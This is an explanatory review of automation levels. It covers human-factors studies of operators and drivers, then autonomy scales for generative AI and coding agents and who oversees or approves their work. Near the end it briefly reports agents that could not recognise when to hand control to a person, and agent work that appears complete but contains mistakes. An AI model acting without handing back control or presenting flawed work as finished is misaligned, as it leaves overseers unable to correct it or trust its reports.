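The correlations measure how consistently an outcome moved with automation, not how far it moved, so a correlation of −0.34 doesn't mean that performance dropped by a third. The result for work after a breakdown comes from nine experiments, five of which showed a decline, and the test for situation awareness only just reached significance. Still, the correlation was higher for routine work than for work after a breakdown in eight of the nine experiments that measured both. The ninth found no effect on either.

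Onnasch and her colleagues also found that the trade-off becomes severe when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments whose conditions crossed that line, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and dropped to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A doctor who receives a computer's diagnosis still has to work out the treatment, which keeps the details of the case in mind. If the computer also picks the treatment, the doctor can agree without working it out. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where it matters that they can take over. They found no middle level that gave the benefits of automation without any of the drawbacks. A Level 2 car is well past the line between analysing information and choosing an action, since it chooses and carries out the steering and braking.

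The figure of −0.90 is less solid than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. In one, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself. When something broke, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. One group had no help, and the others each had an aid. The first aid gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed the plan.

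All the aids improved performance, but students had trouble returning to manual control only after working with the third. The second aid already chose actions and caused no such trouble. So in this experiment the harm appeared a step later than the meta-analysis suggests, when students no longer carried out the repair themselves. Practice at the controls may have mattered more than deciding what to do.

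Manzey and colleagues also found that students followed the aid when it was wrong, at every level of automation. In two earlier studies of similar tasks, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants acted on a false diagnosis. In the 2012 version, students could verify most diagnoses with only two to four mouse clicks, each opening a reading for ten seconds, but many did not open all the readings they needed. Others opened them, saw that they contradicted the aid and discounted them. A third group seems to have looked at the right readings without taking them in. Showing a supervisor the evidence would help the first group, but probably not the third.

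A second experiment in the same paper, on how experience affects reliance, found that a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. This fits the earlier studies, in which people who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked. Letting people experience a few failures during training may therefore be more useful than telling them that failures can happen.

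Contrary to the usual pattern, a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues found that people with the most automated aid did better by hand after it broke down than people whose aid only recommended actions. The most automated aid went ahead with a repair unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time, and its users had spent more time checking the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues caution that the time limit and practice effects make this result hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that a high level of automation need not lead to careless checking if the design gives people a reason and some time to check.

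### Do experts show the same trade-off?

Most participants in these experiments were students who had practised for a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that such results cannot guide the design of nuclear plants or cockpits, where trained operators handle complicated events. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and Jamieson and Skraaning present these alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators.

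| Participants | Setting | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their speciality | Drone routing in a commercial simulator | −0.82 | No figure | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | Several drones in a futuristic scenario | 0 | No figure | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | Medium-fidelity traffic simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
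| Airline pilots | Full-scope flight simulator | +1 | No figure | No figure |
| Licensed nuclear operators | Full-scope plant simulator | 0 | No figure | +1 |

The figures are rank correlations, as before. Only the pilots did better in routine work with more automation. The nuclear operators became more aware of the situation as more of their procedures were automated, which is the opposite of the usual prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the trade-off in complex work. They add that the meta-analysis might have found a stronger trade-off without the expert studies, but the result would then apply only to tasks that students can learn in an afternoon.

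The table gives stronger evidence that experts do not always gain from more automation than that they are safe when it fails, because only the air traffic controllers have a figure for performance after a breakdown. The pilots' study is also less reassuring than its single entry suggests. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft, using an aid that either identified the type of icing or also recommended what to do. Both aids improved their decisions when the information was right. When it was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that recommended actions did more harm. This result in professionals is very close to the trade-off, but the meta-analysis has no breakdown figure for it because it counted only cases in which the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand.

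Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later tested the trade-off directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Expert operators performed realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, and the predicted pattern did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that aspects of the simulation, the measures and the results weaken that conclusion. As their title indicates, they accept that the experiment showed no effect of the degree of automation (DOA) but deny that it properly tested the lumberjack effect. The distinction is reasonable, because the lumberjack effect describes what happens when automation that has been helping people stops helping. If more automation brought the operators no benefit, they may have had little to lose. This explanation is less reassuring for designers,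 who usually add automation because they expect it to help.

Researchers also dispute whether levels of automation are the right tool. Jamieson and Skraaning point to a report for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had based policies on a fixed ranking of automation levels and later dropped them. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, in many combinations that don't fit a single ranking. Jamieson and Skraaning would rather learn from realistic prototypes than refine the levels.

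The trade-off therefore has reasonable support in simplified tasks with newly trained people, but weak and conflicting support in expert work. Expertise could plausibly protect operators, since they know the process well enough to notice when something is wrong. It could also erode over years of working with automation, as Bainbridge argued, which experiments lasting a few hours cannot measure.

### Drivers at Level 2

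Drivers differ from both laboratory students and nuclear operators because they have long experience of driving but usually no training in supervising a car. Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 on simulators, with 1,482 participants in all. They expressed each difference in standard units, where 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving was negligible (0.04), and the margin of error allowed only small differences in either direction. Results varied slightly with the measure of workload. Drivers tended to rate manual driving as harder, but the difference was not significant, and heart rate, brain activity and similar measures showed no difference. Drivers reacted slightly more slowly to a light, sound or vibration under automation. Researchers usually interpret slower reactions as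 a sign of higher workload, but Biondi has argued that they can also mean the driver is under-stimulated.

Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, a medium-sized effect of 0.51. This is the review's firmest result. It held for glances at the instrument panel, glances elsewhere off the road and time spent looking at the road itself, and it showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings. The effect size does not measure how dangerous the extra glances were. US guidelines treat a task as distracting when single glances last longer than two seconds and the total exceeds 12 seconds, and many short glances would stay within those limits.

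The evidence on side tasks, such as texting or adjusting the radio, is weaker. Drivers did slightly more of them under automation overall, but the effect came almost entirely from three simulator samples. On real roads it was small and not statistically significant, and the review found signs of publication bias. People may behave better in a real car because a mistake could hurt them, or because an experimenter sat beside them in nearly all the road studies.

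These results do not support the common claim that partial automation is more tiring than driving by hand. One study in the review filmed 30 drivers for at least 40 minutes a day over six to eight weeks and coded visible signs of fatigue. It found no difference between trips in which they had to use the automation and trips in which they had to drive manually. Some individual studies suggest that automation increases strain and others that it reduces it, particularly on long drives.

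Equal workload and fewer looks at the road don't contradict the claim about required attention. They suggest that drivers put in about as much effort as before but spend some of it on something else. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look around for more stimulation. If so, a driver can feel as busy as usual while supervising less than the car requires.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes in BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for several years (IIHS, 2024). IIHS president David Harkey called the technology "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Crash records matter here because a car that prevents enough crashes by itself might make up for a less attentive driver.

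According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control, or Nissan's partial automation on top of it, brought no further reduction. The Nissans with partial automation had lower crash rates on motorway-type roads, but also on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would seldom have switched the system on. It is therefore doubtful that the system caused either difference, because the people who buy it may drive differently.

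These records cover cars with the feature installed, whether or not the driver was using it at the time of a crash, so a modest benefit on motorways could be hard to see. FI Magazine's *Partial automation doesn't add to safety* also notes that the cars were five to 11 years old and that IIHS accepted that newer systems could do better. Although the records show no benefit, they also do not show that partial automation caused more crashes.

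Emergency braking and lane departure prevention have a better record than partial automation. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that crash reductions for Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 grew as Mazda bundled more features together and improved them. These features act when the driver makes a mistake, whereas partial automation relies on the driver to notice and correct the car's errors, and vigilance research gives good reason to expect that people will do this less reliably.

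### Taking over at Level 3

Drivers use the freedom that Level 3 gives them to do other things. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) compared manual driving, adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving. Its description of highly automated driving is close to Level 3, although some of the studies it pooled involved systems nearer to Level 2.

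| | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload that drivers reported (0 to 100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a display in the car (manual = 100) | 100 | 112 | 261 |

Automating speed alone changed little, because a driver who steers still has to look at the road every few seconds. Once the car also steered, reported workload roughly halved and drivers completed more than two and a half times as many tasks on the display. The workload figures come from 32 studies and the task figures from 12. For Level 2, where drivers still have to watch the road, Vasta and Biondi found no such reduction in workload. The older review relied mostly on simulators and, for this comparison, on drivers' own reports of their workload, so the gap between the two reviews is not due only to the level of automation.

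De Winter and colleagues found that drivers could be more aware of their surroundings under automation than when driving by hand if researchers asked them to look out for objects around the car, or gave them a reason to. Drivers who spent the time on something else were less aware, and Level 3 automation exists largely to let drivers do other things.

When a partly automated car issues a takeover request, the driver has to regain awareness of the traffic within the time the request allows. Drivers in takeover experiments generally respond more slowly if they are holding a device or looking at a screen when the request comes, and faster if they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Most of these experiments measure the time to the first braking or steering movement, but understanding the traffic can take longer. A driver may have both hands on the wheel within a few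 seconds and still not know that there is a motorcycle in the next lane. Koopman estimates that a driver who has tuned out needs tens of seconds to understand the traffic.

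## How have levels of automation been applied to generative AI?

Since 2020, researchers, companies and individual programmers have proposed more than a dozen scales for generative AI. Most run up to Level 5, and many are openly modeled on SAE's driving levels. Driving is a single task whose parts SAE could list, but a chatbot can do tasks as different as writing a poem and drafting a contract, so designers of a scale must first decide what to measure. Some scales are based on how much of a text the machine wrote or how much human help a task needs. Others are based on what the user does while an agent works or who has to fix the problem when the software fails.

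### Who writes and who selects

In *Transparency in Language Generation* (2020), Edwards, Perrone and Doyle adapted the levels of driving automation to text. They worried that people would mistake machine-written language for human writing, and that advertisers and journalists were vague about how much the machine had done. Their scale separates writing the words from choosing which ones appear.

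| Level | Who writes | Who selects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | A letter typed with a spell checker |
| 1 | Person | Person, in advance, as a script | A telephone menu |
| 2 | Person and machine share the work | Either | A Twitter bot that fills gaps in human-written templates |
| 3 | Machine | Person | A published interview with a language model |
| 4 | Machine | Machine, within one domain | AI Dungeon |
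| 5 | Machine | Machine, on any topic | None in 2020 |

Tom Standage, a journalist at *The Economist*, interviewed GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, about the coming year's technology. He received several answers to each question and chose which to publish in the magazine. Edwards and colleagues thought that presenting the interview as the machine's own work hid Standage's part in it, and they rated the interview Level 3.

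AI Dungeon is a text adventure game that also ran on GPT-2 at the time. Players type what their character does and the model writes what happens next. Nobody checks the story before the player reads it, which puts the game at Level 4. This level is much easier to reach for a game than for a car, which has to bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong, because a bad sentence in a game does little harm. Edwards and colleagues warn that a system's level does not necessarily reflect the quality of its output or its usefulness, so a Level 4 system can easily write worse stories than a person working with a Level 2 tool.

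Today's general chatbots meet the literal definition of Level 5. Edwards and colleagues required a Level 5 system to handle both practical transactions and open-ended conversation without modification, and judged that no system had yet done so. Chatbots now do this routinely, so every unedited answer from one belongs at Level 5, whether it is a joke or advice about a dose of medicine. Readers can still use the scale to learn where a text came from, which was its purpose, but not to decide how carefully to check it.

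*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) classifies passages of text by the procedure used to produce them. G0 is wholly human writing, G2 is text from a short prompt, G3 is text from a prompt that specifies things like audience, tone and structure, and G5 is text from a designed pipeline with several steps. Higher levels mean more elaborate procedures, so a G3 passage may contain more of a person's thinking than a G2 passage.

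### What the user does while the agent works

Who wrote the text matters less when the software can also act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names its five levels after the user's role. It illustrates them with an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and whose user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

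At Level 1 the user is an **operator**. They plan the research and do most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked and completes lines of code while the user charts data. At Level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides the work, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. If the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over immediately.

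At Level 3 the user is a **consultant**. The agent plans and carries out most of the research, and it asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and whether the references look reliable. The user can pause the agent or request changes but may not be able to edit its work directly. At Level 4 the user is an **approver**, who sees the plan but isn't asked about it. The agent chooses the datasets itself and stops only when it needs something such as a password or confirmation of the report's format. At Level 5 the user is an **observer**, who receives a finished report, can read a log of what the agent did, and has no control except an emergency off switch.

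Since the agent's ability is the same in all these versions, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while one that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day without supervision. Developers can therefore keep permission prompts when a better model comes out, and dropping them is a choice.

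Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding help one level at a time until it passes some threshold. The least help that suffices determines its level. The result depends partly on ability, so two agents with the same design could receive different levels because one has a better model. This test measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the five roles describe how much its developer lets the user give. The two can differ, since a developer may well sell an agent that needs a collaborator but give the user only an off switch. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which state the highest level at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment.

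In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose a framework for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) that rates a system's performance and generality separately from how much autonomy people give it. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, greater ability "unlocks" new ways of working with AI, up to fully autonomous operation, but does not determine which one people should choose.

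The two scales both use the names "consultant" and "collaborator", but for different levels. In Morris and colleagues' scale, "consultant" is Level 2 and refers to the AI, which does substantial work only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, it is Level 3 and refers to the user, whom the AI calls on. "Collaborator" is Level 3 in the first scale and Level 2 in the second.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind adapt the levels of driving automation into a scale of autonomy from A.0, where the system can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, where it needs no supervision. They separately rate how complex the agent's goals are, how general it is, and its efficacy, or how much it can change its surroundings. An AI financial adviser that recommends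 trades may be as autonomous as one that carries out trades worth millions, but the second can lose the money by itself. The efficacy scale captures that difference, while a scale based only on the user's role would miss much of it.

Researchers disagree about whether to build agents at the top level of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how much control passes from people to the system and argues against building fully autonomous ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also think full autonomy is undesirable unless the system's reach and abilities are tightly limited and its goals reliably match its users'. Feng and colleagues make exceptions for agents in a closed environment, where nothing they do can affect the outside world, and for tasks so complicated that a user's intervention would make the result worse. The second exception is more contentious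 because a user who cannot follow the work cannot tell whether the agent is doing it well. Bainbridge made the same objection about plant operators in 1983.

Companies have begun to use the roles in risk assessment. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts firms' in-house agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. But a role can't protect anyone if the user doesn't know they have it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how much it would do.

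### How much human help a task needs

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) defines the five-level Human Agency Scale, which reverses the driving levels by starting from the person's contribution. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, at H3 the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone, and at H5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. A higher number means more human work, but the researchers stress that higher isn't better.

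Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks, and asked 52 AI experts which level was feasible with current technology. In 45 per cent of occupations, workers chose equal partnership more often than any other level. Shao and colleagues treat these answers as the level workers want, but the survey question asked how much collaboration the task would need. A nurse might think a task needs little human input and still want to do it herself. The experts agreed only moderately about feasible levels, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

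A year later, two of the Stanford researchers who had devised the scale applied it, with new colleagues, to real conversations. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. The model placed 72 per cent of them at H4, which now meant "human leads, AI assists", and 18 per cent at H1 or H2. The share at H1 or H2 was 59 per cent for slide presentations and 5 per cent for personal medical guidance. Almost every kind of task included conversations across the full range of levels, so the researchers concluded that users decide case by case how much control to keep.

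The 72 per cent figure deserves some caution. The sample excluded Claude's agent products, where users are likely to delegate more. The researchers found the model's labelling mistakes on ten conversations, then revised each rating instruction until the model's labels matched their own on those same ten. The transcripts also end before users do anything with the answers, so someone who asked twelve careful questions and then pasted the result into an email unread would probably count as leading.

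### Who deals with failures

Programmers now have the most scales to choose from. *Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fallback from the driving levels, which the scales above leave out. Its ratings apply to a particular set-up of a tool on a particular task under stated conditions, not to a brand as a whole. Staron, a software engineering professor, explains in *Levels of automated code development…*, a summary of the scale, that at Level 2 the tool writes complete functions, which a person fits into the program and checks. At Level 3 it carries out multi-step jobs, such as fixing a bug, and a person deals with whatever it cannot finish. From Level 4 the system itself must recover from failures.

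Chen and colleagues applied the scale to 30 set-ups of current coding tools and placed six at Level 1, nine at Level 2, fifteen at Level 3 and none at Level 4. Three independent raters gave identical levels to 28 of the 30 and scored 0.96 on the same kind of agreement measure used for the experts in the workplace survey. But the raters all read the same prepared summaries of public documentation, and nobody ran the tools. The result shows that people can apply the definitions consistently to what vendors publish, but it is not evidence of how the tools behave.

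*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) is about security, so it defines its six levels by what the agent may do without permission and what a person still approves. At Level 2, the developer approves each set of changes. At Level 3, the agent also runs commands, so a flaw can damage the developer's own computer. At Level 4, the agent does the whole job and the developer reviews only the finished result, by which time a flaw may have reached shared systems. Under this scheme, the same agent can work at Level 2 when each change needs approval and at Level 4 when it runs unattended in the cloud.

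That unattended agent would be at Level 3 on Chen and colleagues' scale, because the developer still has to repair whatever it gets wrong. Both ratings are valid because Jha and colleagues measure how long the agent works without approval, while Chen and colleagues measure who is responsible for failures. Current products work longer without approval, but the developer is still responsible when they fail. A developer who hears "Level 4" and thinks of driverless taxis will wrongly expect the software to recover from its own failures.

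Practitioners tend to describe the same progression as a series of jobs. The programmer Dan Shapiro's scale, listed in Willison's blog post *The Five Levels* (2026), runs from "spicy autocomplete" at Level 0 through intern, junior developer and developer to an engineering team, and ends with a "dark factory" that needs no people. At Level 3, the AI writes most of the code and the human reviews it full-time. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides autonomy into four powers: carrying out a task, splitting it into parts, starting new tasks and reorganising the team. In this model, an agent's powers are set for each task and situation, so it has no fixed level.

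Other fields have adopted both the names and the numbers of the driving levels. *Data Agents* (2026) applies them to software that prepares and analyses data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and search, rates the AI its developers used in their own research. It places experiments and deployment at Level 4 and the design of the model's architecture at Level 2, and concludes that autonomy is better described task by task. The meanings of the levels have drifted considerably, as with Level 3.

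| Scale | Name of Level 3 | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, driving | Conditional automation | Being ready to drive when asked |
| *Data Agents* | Conditional autonomy | Supervising the work |
| *ZGCM-1*, AI research | Conditional autonomy | Approving consequential decisions |
| Chen and colleagues, code | Conditional automation | Dealing with whatever the tool cannot finish |
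| Jha and colleagues, code | Tool-using agent | Supervising the session and approving risky steps |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, agents | Intermediate autonomy | Giving input on critical decisions |
| Shapiro, code | The developer | Reviewing code full time |

In a car, the driver's duty to watch ends at Level 3. The *Data Agents* scale has a level with almost the same name, but the duty to watch continues there, and the developer also keeps supervising on Jha and colleagues' scale. Of the newer scales, Mirsky's comes closest to the meaning of Level 3 in driving. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises Mirsky's Level 3 as requiring an agent to recognise when it cannot handle a situation and hand control to a person. The agents tested in that study could send emails and run commands, but they could not reliably recognise such situations and hand over control, so they seemed to belong at Level 2.

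### Scales for images

No research paper seems to set out levels of automation specifically for image generation. The closest thing is *AI Integration Tiers*, a handout from Kennesaw State University. In its first two tiers, the AI supplies only ideas or thumbnail sketches, and the artist makes the picture. In Tier 3, the artist significantly changes an AI-generated image. In Tier 4, the person only writes prompts, and in Tier 5, a program finds its own topics and makes pictures about them without anyone asking.

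General scales of AI involvement can also cover pictures. The security specialist Daniel Miessler rates any kind of content from 0 to 6. His *AI Influence Level (AIL)* (2023) gives a 3 to the header picture, which he made with the image generator Midjourney. He later split the top of the scale to separate work that a person requested from work that an AI began unprompted, roughly the distinction between Kennesaw's Tiers 4 and 5.

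Tier 4 covers very different kinds of use. A person who types "a modern coffee shop" and accepts the first picture is in the same tier as one who spends an afternoon on forty revisions, because both have only written prompts. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) distinguishes them better, by what each instruction changes. Asking for a brighter picture changes the image. Asking for several rough versions from different camera angles, and then a polished version of the best one, changes the procedure. Deciding halfway through that the picture should sell the coffee, and that the furniture hardly matters, changes the goal. These are not successive levels, since one person may make all three kinds of change within ten minutes.

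### One press release on three scales

If a museum employee asks a chatbot for three drafts of a press release, picks the second and sends it to newspapers unchanged, Edwards and colleagues would class the text as Level 3, because a machine wrote it and a person selected it, as with Standage's interview. But the text also fits their definition of Level 2, which includes machine-generated text that a person selects. Their example of Level 2 is a predictive keyboard whose user picks one word at a time, so the levels may differ in how much text the person chooses at once, but the definitions don't specify an amount.

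Feng and colleagues put ChatGPT Canvas, a workspace for writing with ChatGPT, at Level 1. The employee's chatbot also belongs there, because the employee decided that the museum needed a press release, asked for it, picked a draft and sent it. But a Level 1 agent is supposed to leave matters of preference to the user, and the chatbot chose the headline, the tone and what to leave out.

This interaction best fits H2, minimal human input, on the Human Agency Scale as the 2026 paper by Shao and colleagues applies it to conversations. A rater who regards asking and choosing as leading could defend H4. With the H2 rating, the same five minutes of work fall just past the middle of one scale, at the bottom of another and one step from the most automated end of the Human Agency Scale.

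The ratings differ because each scale covers a different part of the work. Edwards and colleagues consider only the text, which the machine wrote. Feng and colleagues consider the whole job, which the employee ran from the first decision to the sending. The Human Agency Scale compares the person's contribution with the machine's. Changing one detail at a time shows which details affect each scale's rating. Some of the ratings below are judgement calls.

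| What happens | Edwards and colleagues (0 to 5) | Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | Human Agency Scale (H5 to H1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee picks one of three drafts and sends it | 3, though 2 also fits | 1 | H2, possibly H4 |
| Employee picks a draft and rewrites half of it | 2 | 1 | H3 or H4 |
| Chatbot picks a draft and asks permission to send it | 3 or 4 | 4 | H2 |
| Agent writes and sends press releases by itself | 4 | 5 | H1 |
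| Employee picks a draft by its headline and sends it unread | 3, though 2 also fits | 1 | H2, possibly H4 |

The scales agree only when the agent does everything. Rewriting half the draft changes the ratings on Edwards and colleagues' scale and the Human Agency Scale, but not Feng and colleagues' level. Letting the chatbot choose and ask for permission raises Feng and colleagues' level from 1 to 4 but hardly affects the other ratings. The first and last rows have the same ratings, although the employee who sent the text unread is far more likely to have announced the wrong opening date.

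### What the levels leave out

A person who has to decide how closely to read a draft needs to know how often the system makes mistakes, whether the mistakes are visible and what it costs to look for them. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains a harmful error, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *H* the cost of an error that gets through and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worth the effort when

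*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of press releases contain an error that would cost the museum £500, an expected loss of £10 a release. If a ten-minute check costs £4 and finds 60 per cent of the errors, it saves £6 a release on average and is worth doing. If the errors are harder to see and the check finds only 20 per cent, it saves £2 and is not worth doing. The drafts are equally unreliable in both cases, and the employee's level is the same on all three scales.

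Most of the scales deliberately leave out **how often the system errs**. Edwards and colleagues separate level from quality, and *ZGCM-1* does the same for its own levels. This is reasonable for a description of roles, and the driving levels do it too. But a car has to satisfy a regulator before it drives itself on the road, whereas anyone can run a general agent unsupervised on a task nobody has tested it on. A single error rate would also be misleading, because the same model may do well on one task and badly on a similar one.

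**Whether errors are visible** matters at least as much. Some errors are silent, meaning that neither the output nor the available checks reveal them. The 2026 study of Claude conversations found that people hand over the most control when they want slides, converted documents or spreadsheets, and the researchers suggest that mistakes in such work are easy to catch and correct. That is plausible for a garbled slide but less so for a spreadsheet, where a wrong formula can produce a number that looks normal. The two kinds of work can therefore need quite different checks even at the same level of automation.

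**The effort of checking** hardly appears in these frameworks. Feng and colleagues come closest, listing how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping what the agent proposes as an open question for Level 4. A user counts as an "approver" whether a permission prompt takes two seconds to understand or requires reading 600 lines of code. The frameworks cover harm better. Jha and colleagues list how far a flaw can spread at each level, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's possible effect on the world.

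*Soei* (2026) proposes tying a coding agent's level to evidence about its errors. The agent receives a level for one class of tasks only after its test results meet a set standard, and loses it automatically if the results get worse, for example after a change of model. At the level where people stop approving each step, the agent must verify or flag every claim it makes about its work, so the reviewer reads only the claims that remain doubtful. Nobody has yet shown the scheme's benefits in practice, and it relies on tests that pass or fail, which exist for programs but not for press releases.

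## Can one level describe a model with uneven abilities?

Levels 3 and 4 of driving automation depend on an operating domain that people can describe in advance and the system can recognise in use. A general chatbot has no such domain. It accepts any typed request and answers in much the same fluent prose whether or not it is good at the task.

### What makes an operating domain useful

SAE's definition of an operational design domain, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), mentions limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. A rain sensor, a map or a clock can check such conditions before the car makes any mistake. If tests show that a car drives badly in heavy rain, its makers can exclude heavy rain from the domain. After that, nobody has to judge the car's driving to know that it has left its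 domain.

Any description of a system's operating conditions is approximate, and nobody can list every relevant condition in advance. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) points out that operating domains simplify the real conditions even in driving and aviation, and that some ways of writing these domains down cannot express limits that depend on a combination of conditions. For example, a low sun and a wet road might each be harmless alone but dangerous together. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser to the US road safety agency describes a driverless Cruise taxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in 2023. The taxi's model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus.

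*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the risks of a general model are intractable to evaluate without a defined operating domain, because the model has too many possible applications. It proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. Separate assessments matter all the more because a model's success on one task is not a good guide to its success on another.

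### Uneven ability in text and code

One level often can't describe a generative model, because the model may succeed at some tasks and fail at others that look similar or no harder. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, named this "jagged intelligence" in 2024 and added that it is not always obvious which tasks a model will fail. In people, he wrote, many abilities rise together from birth to adulthood, so we can guess a good deal about a colleague from a few examples of their work. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* contrasts two cases. In the summer of 2025, AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

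In the best-known experiment on the consequences, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On 18 tasks within the model's competence, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced better work. On another task, which the researchers had chosen to lie outside its competence, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants working without it. One task is a narrow basis for estimating the size of the effect, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so the results are no longer a guide to which tasks models find easy or hard. But the experiment still shows that skilled people can fail to notice when a task is beyond a model's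 competence.

Later tests suggest that the boundary cuts across professions and subjects. In 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, and asked experts to compare the models' results with those of human professionals without knowing which was which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the models did well when the prompt contained the whole brief, the data and the required format. They did less well in work that depends on long-standing relationships or on inferring what a client wants but hasn't said. A museum employee might therefore get a good letter when she supplies a complete fact sheet and a poor one when she writes to a donor whose history only her colleagues know, even if she words both requests the same way.

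The most detailed recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a report on how its own researchers use coding agents. The agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's estimates for some broader categories of work, which overlap with the narrower ones.

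| Kind of research work | Estimated share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

Launching and monitoring a training run are related jobs, but the agents succeeded more than twice as often at monitoring. Researchers can use this table because they can easily tell which of the two jobs they are doing. However, it doesn't show which tasks within each job are likely to fail. Even in monitoring, about a fifth of the tasks failed, and TechRadar reports that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

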